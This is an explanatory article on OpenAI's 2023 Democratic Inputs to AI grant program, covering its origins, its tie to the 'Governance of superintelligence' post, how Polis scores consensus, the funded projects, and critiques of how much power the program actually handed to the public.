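# OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grants: the May 2023 launch and design

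## How the grants came about and their link to "Governance of superintelligence"

On 25 May 2023 the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design and try out a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. It made the offer in a post on OpenAI's website, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) ("the announcement"). Individuals and organizations anywhere in the world could apply, and OpenAI promised free public access to the results.

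When the grants launched in May 2023, ChatGPT was about six months old, and OpenAI's staff set the rules for its behavior. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), posted on 16 February, explained the procedure. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. Human reviewers then rate samples of its output under guidelines that OpenAI writes, and the model generalizes from those ratings to requests that nobody foresaw. Some guidelines were specific, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content. Others were looser, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Staff met the reviewers every week to resolve unclear points.

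OpenAI's nonprofit paid for the grants and controlled the commercial company that ran ChatGPT. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It still controls the business, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its wealth is recent, as it entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand, so a million-dollar program was probably a large expense for it in 2023.

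### From an old idea to a program

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised a similar idea in 2016, when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, as The New Atlantis later recalled. OpenAI made a more definite promise in its February 2023 post, writing that people should make many decisions about "defaults" and "hard bounds" collectively. A default is the behavior a user gets without requesting a change, and a hard bound is a limit that no user can change. Making all of these decisions alone would break the company's charter commitment to avoid undue concentration of power. OpenAI said it was already in the early stages of piloting ways to collect public input.

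Altman described the ideal a month later in a podcast interview (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). Everyone on earth would meet for something like the US Constitutional Convention, debate where to draw the limits, and agree on rules that all could accept, even if nobody got exactly what they wanted. AI companies would then build systems that followed those rules. He conceded that this was impractical as described and said OpenAI was looking for the closest workable version. He also ruled out handing the job to the United Nations and accepting whatever it decided. He said OpenAI had to stay heavily involved because it would be accountable if the system failed and knew more than others about what was coming.

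In early May 2023, OpenAI sought expert help with running a process for democratic input. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024), a TIME story, describes a meeting at the company's San Francisco headquarters between Colin Megill and seven OpenAI staff, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who wanted his help. Megill had co-founded Polis, an open-source tool in which people vote on one another's short statements, and had worked on it for more than a decade. According to TIME's summary of his view, elections make voters squeeze a multitude of beliefs into one vote every few years, so the result reflects the public badly and pushes it toward polarization. This view probably appealed to OpenAI because the company had dozens of separate questions about chatbot behavior, few of which have a yes-or-no answer.

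Perrigo reported that Megill went on to advise OpenAI on tools for public deliberation, and that the company hoped to avoid the mistakes social media firms had made. The meeting took place about three weeks before the announcement. It can't have been the start of OpenAI's interest, since the February post came first, and Megill more likely contributed to the method than to the idea.

Altman pictured the method somewhat differently from Megill. In an interview that November, which Perrigo described in his newsletter, Altman spoke of "mass-scale direct democracy" and said that AI could "just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". That is closer to a very large survey than to the convention he had imagined in March, where people would have had to listen to each other.

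Another of OpenAI's outside partners was the Collective Intelligence Project, a small organization working on new ways to govern powerful technologies. It was founded by Divya Siddarth, a political economist who had worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at the AI lab DeepMind. In the announcement, OpenAI called the organization a partner on public input and said that OpenAI was contributing to its forthcoming Alignment Assemblies, pilots in which groups of people, sometimes representative samples of a population, learn about AI and say what they want from it. In OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a talk posted that July, Siddarth explained that one line of pilots asked people which risks worried them most, so that the answers could guide developers' tests of their models. Siddarth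 thought that anyone running such a process should know beforehand which decision it was meant to affect and whom to ask. In the same talk, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said she had been working with the two founders for "the past few months", which suggests that the partnership was under way by the announcement or soon after.

### The people behind the announcement

Seven OpenAI staff members signed it. Zaremba was the most senior. Ahmad, a policy researcher, ran the company's public input projects, its red teaming (asking outsiders to attack a model to find its flaws) and its access program for outside researchers. Tyna Eloundou and Sandhini Agarwal also worked on policy research, and Eloundou had recently led a study of how language models might affect jobs. Jade Leung led work on AI governance. Shibani Santurkar, a machine learning researcher, had just worked with colleagues at Stanford to compare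 the opinions language models express with those of different groups of Americans. The seventh was Arka Dhar.

The acknowledgments suggest whose thinking influenced the program. Besides Megill, Siddarth and Huang, OpenAI thanked the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has argued for assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, and Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist who works on the mathematics of choosing them fairly. The list also includes the political scientist Margaret Levi, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the AI governance researchers Aviv Ovadya and Elizabeth Seger, and Michiel Bakker of DeepMind, who had trained a language model to draft statements that people with opposing views could accept. Most of them worked in North America or Britain, a narrow base for a program that OpenAI hoped would lead to a global process.

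OpenAI's staff have given both public-spirited and commercial reasons for the grants. Teddy Lee, a product manager whom OpenAI thanked in the announcement, explained these reasons a year later in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). Lee did not think anyone could trust a small group always to choose well for the rest of humanity. He also expected that models closer to what the public wants would give legislators less reason to take severe action, and that models better suited to local cultures would sell better. Lee was speaking for himself and after the fact, but nothing in the 2023 texts contradicts these reasons.

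### The superintelligence post

On 22 May, three days before the announcement, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) by Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. They defined superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that because superintelligence might threaten human existence, the world could not wait for harm before acting, and they made three proposals.

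- The leading developers should coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project for existing efforts to join, or the developers could agree to cap how fast the most advanced AI improves each year.
- An international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, should oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow.
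- Researchers need to find out how to make a superintelligence safe at all, which the three called an open question.

"Governance of superintelligence" argued that companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" should be exempt from the rules it proposed for more powerful systems, including licenses and audits, because the risks of existing AI seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies.

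"Governance of superintelligence" discusses public input in one short paragraph near the end. The three wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI ...", and that each user should have a lot of control within those wide bounds. They said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, but that OpenAI planned to experiment.

The larger proposals remain unfinished. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), OpenAI still wanted an international organization that could help slow development when needed. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman returned to the idea of a shared cap, this time on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not name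 anyone to check that developers comply. In the 2023 version, that was the inspectorate's job. They also wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which again leaves a question to the public.

### The grants as the promised experiment

The grants were the experiment that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had said was coming. "Governance of superintelligence" and the grant announcement both state, in almost the same words, that the governance and deployment of the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". The announcement also called the grants a step toward democratic processes for overseeing AGI "and, ultimately, superintelligence". Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thanked Zaremba and Leung in the first text, and Zaremba and Leung then signed the announcement and thanked all three. Both texts also thank Miles Brundage, a policy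 researcher at the company.

The timing also suggests that the plan was nearly ready for publication when the three founders wrote that OpenAI "planned to experiment". The announcement came three days later with a timetable, a list of policy questions and criteria for judging entries, which would have taken longer than that to prepare.

Brockman introduced the idea publicly that same week at AI Forward, a conference in San Francisco. He said that OpenAI was starting to think about "democratic decision making" and did not want to sit in Silicon Valley writing rules for everyone, according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023). His model was Wikipedia, where people with very different views have to agree on one article that meets shared standards. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is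 Like Nuclear Power* reported the remark alongside the superintelligence post. Wikipedia was also the first example OpenAI gave grant applicants for inspiration. The comparison suits the drafting of a common text among people who disagree, but it works less well for representation because Wikipedia's editors are self-selected.

The grants, though, were narrower than the problem that was supposed to justify them. "Governance of superintelligence" called for public oversight of the most powerful systems and of decisions about releasing them. The grants covered the behavior of assistants like ChatGPT, which the three founders had just exempted from their proposed inspectorate. A team could win a grant for a process to decide how a chatbot should talk about politicians, but OpenAI was not asking the public whether it should release its next model. OpenAI acknowledged the narrow scope and described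 such processes as "stepping stones". Starting small was reasonable, since a method that fails on small questions is unlikely to work on large ones. But success on small questions would be weak evidence that a company would let the same method decide on a release worth billions.

### Individual countries or the whole world

The two texts seem to contradict each other on whether individual countries should decide what an AI may say. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted the international authority to keep to existential risk and stay out of issues "that should be left to individual countries", such as what an AI may say. In the grant announcement, OpenAI wrote that no single individual, company "or even country" should dictate decisions about how AI behaves. The examples it gave just before this were largely about what an AI says, such as when it should criticize public figures and how it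 should present disputed views.

The statements are compatible if read narrowly. The three founders were limiting the powers of a safety inspectorate, and a person can want inspectors to leave speech alone without thinking that governments alone should decide what is allowed. The warning in the announcement is most naturally read as being about one country dictating to all the others, which a country doesn't do when it sets rules for its own residents.

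Altman's March interview supports a fuller reconciliation. In The Singju Post's transcript, he describes three layers: the world agrees on very broad bounds, countries set their own rules within them (on free speech, for example), and users adjust the system within what their country permits. Parts of the announcement match this scheme. OpenAI said some questions might be better put to people in a particular area than to a worldwide group, and one of its suggested policy questions was whether an AI's answers should change with the user's location.

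Altman and the announcement put these layers in a different order. For Altman in March, the worldwide agreement was the outer limit and countries had to fit inside it. In the announcement, OpenAI asked for rules "within the bounds defined by the law", so a democratic process could decide only what the law left open. OpenAI did not specify whose law it meant. The order matters when a worldwide agreement conflicts with a country's law. Suppose a worldwide assembly decides that chatbots should give sourced criticism of any politician on request, and one government forbids criticism of its president. On Altman's ordering, the government has stepped outside the agreed bounds, and OpenAI would have to defy it or leave the country. If the law comes first, the assembly's rule does not apply in that country.

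## What OpenAI meant by a "democratic process"

OpenAI's announcement defined a democratic process as one in which a "broadly representative group of people" exchange opinions, deliberate, and settle on an outcome through a "transparent decision making process". OpenAI footnoted each of these parts and left applicants a lot of freedom in all of them.

On representation, OpenAI wrote that the right group depends on the question. A question about a minority might need extra members of that minority, and one about children might need teachers and psychologists. This is sensible advice, but it uses "representative" loosely, because psychologists on a panel add expertise without making it more like the population. Someone also has to decide beforehand which groups a question concerns.

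OpenAI described deliberation as a process that brings opinions to light and helps people understand one another and reconsider their views. In a well-run discussion, people argue from their values rather than from misunderstandings. A discussion succeeds if it leads to more consensus, a deeper understanding of opposing views, or both, so it can succeed even if everyone still disagrees at the end.

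For the decision itself, OpenAI suggested electing representatives, majority voting, liquid democracy or sortition. In liquid democracy, people can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. The original voter can take it back at any time. For example, someone with no view on medical advice could lend their vote to a doctor. A few popular delegates may end up with a lot of power, however. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as many courts do for juries. The people chosen still need a voting rule. OpenAI didn't explain what would make any of these methods transparent.

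The parts also conflict with each other. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a "trilemma" between participation, political equality and deliberation, and explores whether language models could ease it. A weekend of discussion can work for a hundred people chosen by lot, but not for a hundred thousand. A website can take input from that many, but keen people with time to spare will be overrepresented. OpenAI hoped AI would help here too, for example by letting large numbers of people communicate more efficiently.

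### The models OpenAI named

OpenAI listed nine sources of inspiration, a mix of websites, organizations and proposals. Most meet only part of the definition.

| Model | What it is | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Volunteers edit shared articles and argue over changes | Deliberation |
| Twitter Community Notes | Users rate notes on posts, and a note appears if raters who usually disagree find it helpful | A decision rule |
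| DemocracyNext | An organization that promotes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot | A representative group, deliberation |
| Platform Assemblies | A proposal that technology companies put policy questions to such assemblies | A representative group, deliberation |
| Metagov | A research group that studies and builds tools for online self-government | Decision rules |
| RadicalxChange | A movement known for quadratic voting, in which people spend credits to show how much they care | A decision rule |
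| People Powered | A network that supports participatory budgeting and similar programs | Deliberation, a decision rule |
| Collective Response Systems | People answer an open question and rate one another's answers | An exchange of opinions, a way to rank them |
| Polis | People vote on one another's statements, and software groups them by their votes | An exchange of opinions, a way to find agreement |

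Only the two assembly models include a representative group by design. The online tools are open to whoever joins, unless the organizer recruits a sample separately.

### How Polis works

OpenAI modeled its own illustration on Polis, which makes the workings of Polis the best guide to what the company had in mind. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, a paper by the tool's developers, described them. A conversation goes like this:

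1. The convener, meaning whoever runs the conversation, writes a prompt and some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own.
3. The software chooses each person's next statement partly at random. It favors statements that are new, that attract agreement, or that help to place people on the map of opinion.
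4. It records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.
5. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. People who vote alike land close together.
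6. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that best separates them.
7. It scores each statement by how well it does in all the groups.

Small and colleagues call this score "group-aware consensus", and others call it group-informed consensus. For a statement c and groups g₁, g₂ and so on, the formula is:

C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …

P(g, c) = (1 + agree votes on c in group g) / (2 + all votes on c in group g)

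P estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 make P one half before anyone has voted and keep a couple of early votes from looking like unanimity.

Because the formula multiplies the groups' support, a statement that one group rejects scores badly however popular it is elsewhere. Suppose everyone votes in a group of 800 people and a group of 200. One statement wins 760 votes in the large group and 40 in the small one, or 80 percent overall. Another wins 560 and 140, or 70 percent overall. The first statement would win a simple count, but Polis scores it at 0.19 and the second at 0.49.

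Group size hardly affects the score, so a group of 200 people can give a low score to a statement that 800 others like. The number of groups does matter. A statement with 80 percent support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five, so scores can be compared only within one conversation. Polis also sets no passing score. Small and colleagues describe the result as a map "to be fed to subsequent processes", so Polis leaves the decision to someone else. It also allows little deliberation, because participants can't reply to each other and may never learn why anyone voted as they did.

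The grouping is less definite than the formula makes it look. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters and, where possible, recalculated the number of groups from the final votes. The result matched Polis's own number in 70 of 112 conversations and was higher in most of the others. The live software builds each new map on the previous one, so the course of the conversation affects how many groups it finds. Gelauff doesn't treat either number as correct. The number matters because a statement that unites two groups may not unite four.

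Agreement is also the usual outcome on Polis. Gelauff found that about 82 percent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis's rule for choosing which statement to show next may contribute to this. Under the version that its developers intended to be in use in 2023, a statement that ten people had all supported got 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that ten people had all rejected. A popular statement is therefore weak evidence that a divided public has found common ground.

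*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that filling the gaps with averages attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The gaps can be large. In Gelauff's data, the median conversation had 128 statements, while the median number of votes per participant was about 33. Polis's consensus score uses only real votes, but it uses them within groups based partly on the filled-in table.

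### The mock dialogue

OpenAI illustrated its idea with an invented conversation in which ChatGPT runs something like Polis. A Japanese blog post, *【和訳】AIのルールはどのように決めるべきなのか* (2023), reproduced the conversation two days after the announcement. A Korean developer, 솔웅 (2023), reproduced it four days later, with the same figures, in a piece titled *May 25, 2023*.

The topic is how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes. ChatGPT presents another participant's statement that personalization must exclude certain controversial topics, such as views on substance use. The user disagrees, saying that drinking or taking drugs is each person's own choice. ChatGPT then describes two groups: Cluster A, with 112,043 people, mostly supports limits, while Cluster B, with 236,031, puts individual choice first even in harmful matters. ChatGPT places the user in Cluster B.

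The user considers proposing that AI may produce harmful content if it adds a disclaimer, but ChatGPT finds that someone has already submitted a nearly identical statement. The user asks for ideas. ChatGPT suggests that people might agree more about protecting children, and the user proposes that AI-generated content for children be held to different standards. ChatGPT submits the statement, which reaches 95 percent agreement.

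OpenAI wanted a method that favors statements with support in both clusters. Cluster B makes up 68 percent of the 348,074 participants, so under majority rule it could pass any statement without one vote from A. If everyone votes, 5 percent of participants, or about 17,400 people, don't agree with the statement about children. Even if all of them belong to A, they are less than 16 percent of that cluster, so at least 84 percent of A must support the statement, and its Polis score would be at least 0.84. A statement that everyone in B supported and everyone in A opposed would score almost zero.

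That calculation fails if only some people vote. In Polis, many participants never see a given statement, so if few people vote on it, the 95 percent who agree could all come from B. A real system would need to report support within each cluster, because an overall percentage isn't enough to establish that both clusters agree.

The winning statement also doesn't answer the question, because it calls for different standards for children without specifying them and doesn't resolve the dispute about adults. ChatGPT summarized each camp's views, judged which proposals were duplicates and suggested the subject that won. A company that uses its own chatbot to run a debate about that chatbot's rules would have to show that these steps were fair, and the example includes no check on them.

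OpenAI made up all of these figures, and they are very large for Polis. The biggest conversation Gelauff found, run by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, had 33,547 participants, about a tenth as many as in OpenAI's example.

### What OpenAI expected to go wrong

OpenAI warned applicants that a democratic process can fail in several ways. It may represent a minority or even the majority badly, special interests may manipulate it, and participants may know too little. It may also be participation washing, or consulting people for show. OpenAI asked for teams that would address these failures in advance. It called the processes it wanted "democratic-in-spirit" because a truly democratic one would be hard to design.

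For participation washing, OpenAI linked to *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* by Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020). They distinguish unpaid or unnoticed work, such as the clicks that train a model, from short-term consultation and from long partnerships that give communities real influence. They warn that consultation can become a performance in which experts ignore what people tell them. OpenAI's program, a few months of experiments with no binding result, fits their description of consultation fairly well.

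Sloane and colleagues also argue that good participation depends on its setting and fits badly with the industry's wish for products that work everywhere at little extra cost. OpenAI took its warning about sham consultation from their paper, but the paper also gives reasons to doubt the scalable methods OpenAI wanted.

### Six assumptions in the call

Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, took up this line of criticism after the ten funded teams had reported. They compared OpenAI's call with the teams' reports and related publications, looking for underlying assumptions. They contacted all ten teams and heard from six, four through interviews and two by email. They identified six assumptions, and at least one funded team had departed from or complicated each of them.

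- Participation must scale. The Common Ground team kept conversations small by running many video calls of three or four people with an AI facilitator.
- The public should shape one general-purpose model. Ubuntu-AI worked with African artists on a separate image generator, designed to credit and pay them.
- One procedure can serve every topic and group. Inclusive.AI tried different voting methods with two underserved groups and found that satisfaction varied with people's trust in AI.
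- The output should be abstract principles. The Case Law team collected judgments on particular cases, such as how a chatbot should advise someone whose guest won't leave.
- People should reach consensus on those principles. The Recursive Public team mapped the range of opinion because it feared that a focus on consensus would hide it.
- Participants should represent the whole population. Inclusive.AI deliberately recruited disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South.

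The list describes the call's emphasis fairly but somewhat overstates its terms. OpenAI's footnotes allow for extra minority members and for deliberation that ends in understanding without agreement. The pressure toward consensus comes mostly from the mock dialogue, where ChatGPT tells the user that the "ultimate goal" is a statement both clusters can accept. That example seems to have influenced the projects. Moats and Ganguly found that almost all of them were variations on Polis, and thought the call was the likely reason. OpenAI also chose the winners, so its preferences could have had the same effect.

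Moats and Ganguly tried a more open-ended session with a few teachers in Kolkata. They expected complaints that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western, but the teachers didn't mind that. One worried instead that ChatGPT would give similar questions to schools across the country, so that students could predict their tests. This was only one informal session, but a vote on prepared statements could easily miss a concern like that.

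### Consensus in practice

One funded project directly tests the points about consensus and representation. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Each set of guidelines took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans.

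A first panel of 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, answered open questions and rated one another's answers. The team then ranked the answers by their lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. This is stricter than Polis's formula, because high support elsewhere can't make up for one reluctant group. GPT-4 turned the top answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the team picked 7 to 15. Experts and a second panel suggested changes, and about 1,000 new people voted on the result. The percentages in favor were:

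| Guidelines | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 78 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| Wars and conflicts | 85 | 79 | 77 | 81 |
| Vaccines | 87 | 76 | 72 | 78 |

Support of at least 72 percent in every party, even on vaccines, is good evidence that consensus on a divisive subject is possible. It is better evidence than the mock dialogue's 95 percent because the guidelines contain specific instructions. Still, support was lower for the clauses closest to the dispute. Advice to consult a medical professional had 94 percent support, while a clause on presenting conflicting evidence about vaccines had 64 percent.

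OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of the ten projects, reported that every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced results that these people strongly opposed.

The team's safeguard compared people by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, so it couldn't protect a minority spread evenly across those groups. If 10 percent of every group rejected all restrictions, a guideline could still have 90 percent support in each group, and the lowest figure wouldn't show that anyone had a settled objection. Grouping people by how they vote, as Polis does, might reveal such a minority, but only if the software put it in its own group. Konya and colleagues acknowledged that their measure captures a narrow idea of consensus. They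 proposed a more flexible formula that can adjust the weight given to large groups and to the least satisfied group, but they left the right weights as an open question.

In OpenAI's mock dialogue, by contrast, the people who put individual choice first outnumber the others two to one, and they learn to accommodate a minority that wants more limits. The people most opposed to limits in the real sessions held a similar, though not identical, position, but they were the minority, and the process had no good way to accommodate them.

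Moats and Ganguly's criticism of consensus is therefore partly right. Seeking agreement across parties worked, but it did little for people whose objections didn't follow party lines. Other teams tried to address this directly. OpenAI noted that the Generative Social Choice team presented several key positions instead of a single winner, and that Inclusive.AI let people spread voting tokens to show how strongly they felt. With either method, someone must still make a decision when an assistant has to answer a question or refuse it.

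### Who counts as the public

The sample was another weakness. Konya and colleagues balanced their participants against the US census, yet only 7 percent were Hispanic, compared with 19 percent of the population. Their participants were also more excited about AI than Americans in general. Some other teams had a similar problem with people recruited online, and OpenAI reported that people who were more optimistic about AI tended to be more supportive of how models behave. The 72 percent figure may therefore be somewhat high.

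More careful recruitment could reduce that error, but it wouldn't settle whom the sample ought to represent. OpenAI called for a representative group without specifying the population it should represent. In *Who is the public?*, written after a workshop at Berkeley that August, Dai (2026) considers three candidates: people who use AI, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Each group provides different information. Users' conversations show what people do with a chatbot, but not why or what happened afterward. Researchers can ask study participants about both, but they only hear from people willing to take part for the pay offered, which is often no more than $10 an hour in academic work, though Konya and colleagues paid $12 to $15.

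The choice could change the answers a company gets. Dai describes polling presented at the workshop in which AI experts and users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A panel of ChatGPT's users might therefore want looser rules than a panel of citizens, many of whom feel the effects of AI without having chosen to use it. Polis doesn't resolve this either, because the convener effectively decides who hears about a conversation, as Gelauff points out. In OpenAI's program, each team chose whom to consult, and Konya's team chose the American public for rules that could apply to assistants used around the world.

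## Which questions the public could answer, and how much the answers would count

OpenAI gave applicants eight policy questions, all about model behavior, meaning what an AI system says, refuses or does in response to its users. Each team had to try out its process on at least one of them or on a question of its own. Grouped by subject, the eight were:

- Personalization: how far should an assistant like ChatGPT adapt to a user's tastes, and where should it stop?
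- Public figures: how should an assistant respond to questions about "public figure viewpoints"? It might stay neutral, refuse, or give sources.
- Advice and support (two questions): under what conditions, if any, may an assistant give medical, financial or legal advice? In which cases, if any, should it offer emotional support?
- Pictures of people (two questions): may a model that handles both images and text identify someone's gender, race, emotion or name from a picture? And when a user asks for a picture of "a CEO" or "a nurse" and adds no detail, how should the model choose between showing varied people and showing similar ones?
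- Rights and local culture: what principles should guide AI on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, where human rights may conflict with local custom or law? Should its answers change with location or culture?
- Content limits: which categories of content, if any, should developers restrict, and by what criteria?

Most press reports quoted three other questions, which OpenAI had used in its introduction to illustrate why AI needs rules beyond the law but didn't include in the list for teams. These were when an AI should condemn or criticize public figures, how it should present disputed views, and whose persona it should reflect by default (the median person in the world, in the user's country, in the user's demographic group, or something else). The questions on the list are more practical, and more of them concern everyday uses of ChatGPT.

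### Why yes or no would not do

OpenAI encouraged teams to pick questions that a simple yes or no couldn't settle. On the question about location, for example, a panel might vote that answers should change with local culture. It would still be unclear whether that means the culture of the user or of the place the user is asking about, and whether the change may affect the facts included or only the tone. A no vote wouldn't be much clearer, because someone would still have to write the single answer that everyone gets.

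*CoVal*, a later OpenAI study (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), includes a case of this kind. It reports the criteria that participants wrote or rated for a user's request about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. One criterion would limit the answer to economics, without moral or religious comment unless the user asks for it. Another would add Islamic context, and a third would add the drawbacks for women. People who favor different criteria could all vote yes to local adaptation and still want different answers.

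The researchers reduced the list to four compatible criteria: a neutral tone, sourced facts about the advantages, a mention of the effect on gender equality, and simple analogies. A developer could act on these criteria but not on a simple yes. However, the shortlist left out the Islamic context, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that such shortlists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

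### Why OpenAI kept to model behavior

OpenAI chose a narrow scope because it could then run A/B tests on the recommendations. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the existing version of a product and others a changed version, then compares the results. If a panel recommended that ChatGPT comfort distressed users but also suggest a helpline, OpenAI could apply the rule to half of those users and see how many in each group sought help, complained or left. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups would probably be due to the rule.

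This was a sensible reason, since teams would be working on something OpenAI could change and measure. It also favored questions whose effects appear quickly in the behavior of individual users. OpenAI can't test effects on the labor market by splitting its users into two groups. OpenAI conceded that a democratic process could address many issues outside the grant's scope, including guidelines for using AI in particular settings, AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits.

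OpenAI also wrote that the specific answers mattered less than progress on the process for reaching them. A team could therefore do what OpenAI wanted even if nobody ever used the policy it produced.

Practice on these eight questions would carry over only partly to overseeing superintelligence, OpenAI's long-term aim. Most people can judge a chatbot's reply to a grieving user, and OpenAI can withdraw a bad rule. But judging whether a superintelligence is safe to release requires technical evidence that few people can assess without help, and a mistake might be permanent.

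Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Democratic AI is Possible* that a company has the strongest moral case for handing over a decision when it affects third parties who can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify consulting the public. Some of OpenAI's questions fit these conditions better than others. Identifying people from photographs affects strangers who may never have used the product, while personalization mostly affects the user, who can often change the settings. OpenAI's call did not cover one of the paper's examples, the safety threshold a model must meet before release.

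### How much power OpenAI handed over

OpenAI wrote that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions". The parenthesis left room for binding decisions later, but OpenAI did not promise them. It said only that it hoped new tools would "more directly inform decisions in the future". It also described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation.

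Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for this, modeled on the levels that engineers use to grade self-driving cars. It measures how much power an organization has transferred in a particular area of decision-making. Here it is with emotional support as the example:

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Staff write the rule |
| L1 | Informs the company, which picks the question and interprets the result | A panel gives its views and staff write the rule |
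| L2 | Produces a finished decision, which the company can change or veto only by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | The panel's rule takes effect unless it fails a published safety test |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the panel's remit | The panel's rule takes effect |
| L4 | Starts automatically under conditions set beforehand, and binds | A panel meets before every major release |
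| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Several public bodies, checking one another, control the whole procedure |

Ovadya and colleagues mention OpenAI's grants as an early experiment but don't assign them a level. By their definitions, the program reached L1 at most, because OpenAI started it, chose the subject and kept full discretion over the results. Where OpenAI didn't use a team's answers in any decision, the program stayed at L0.

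OpenAI's competitors weren't far ahead. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Community Forums on AI at L1. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a chatbot, which Ovadya and colleagues describe as arguably a move from L0 to L1. Anthropic trained a research model on those principles and used one clause in a released model, which is more than OpenAI had committed to.

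A process can reach a high level without being democratic in other respects. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which counts as L4, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. Ovadya, who devised the scale with his co-authors, had advised OpenAI on the grants, and several of the co-authors had worked on funded projects, so they may be readier than an outsider to see a non-binding experiment as a useful stage.

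### Farrell's argument

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He made his case in November 2023, in Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Democracy means making decisions that count. If a company can ignore the outcome, the public is only giving it advice.
2. People often don't know which policy they want, because they don't know how it would affect them. Unions, parties and other groups work this out with their members and then fight for it. Farrell took this point from his colleague Hahrie Han.
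3. Interests conflict, and powerful companies tend to present their own as everyone's, often sincerely. Other people need enough power to resist them, which the economist J.K. Galbraith called countervailing power. Reaching consensus with the company isn't necessarily a good aim.
4. OpenAI set the agenda. It kept to awkward questions that it would rather not answer itself and that didn't directly interfere with its profits.

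Farrell concluded that OpenAI wanted democracy without the politics. He preferred the example of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which had just reached a deal with the film studios after months on strike. The studios had wanted permanent rights to AI replicas of actors, but the union instead won its members a share in the profits from the technology. Farrell strongly suspected that this would do more to democratize AI than any number of OpenAI competitions, though he didn't object to researchers taking the money.

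He was right that the results had no force. His claim about profits is weaker because he quoted only the three questions from OpenAI's introduction. The list for applicants included personalization, which is one of the product's selling points, and medical, legal and financial advice, where a strict rule would remove some of its most valuable uses. OpenAI did put commercially important questions to the public, but it wrote the list, limited the program to model behavior, and left out the distribution of benefits, which is close to what the actors were fighting over. Because the results weren't binding, even an answer that threatened OpenAI's revenue would have cost it very little.

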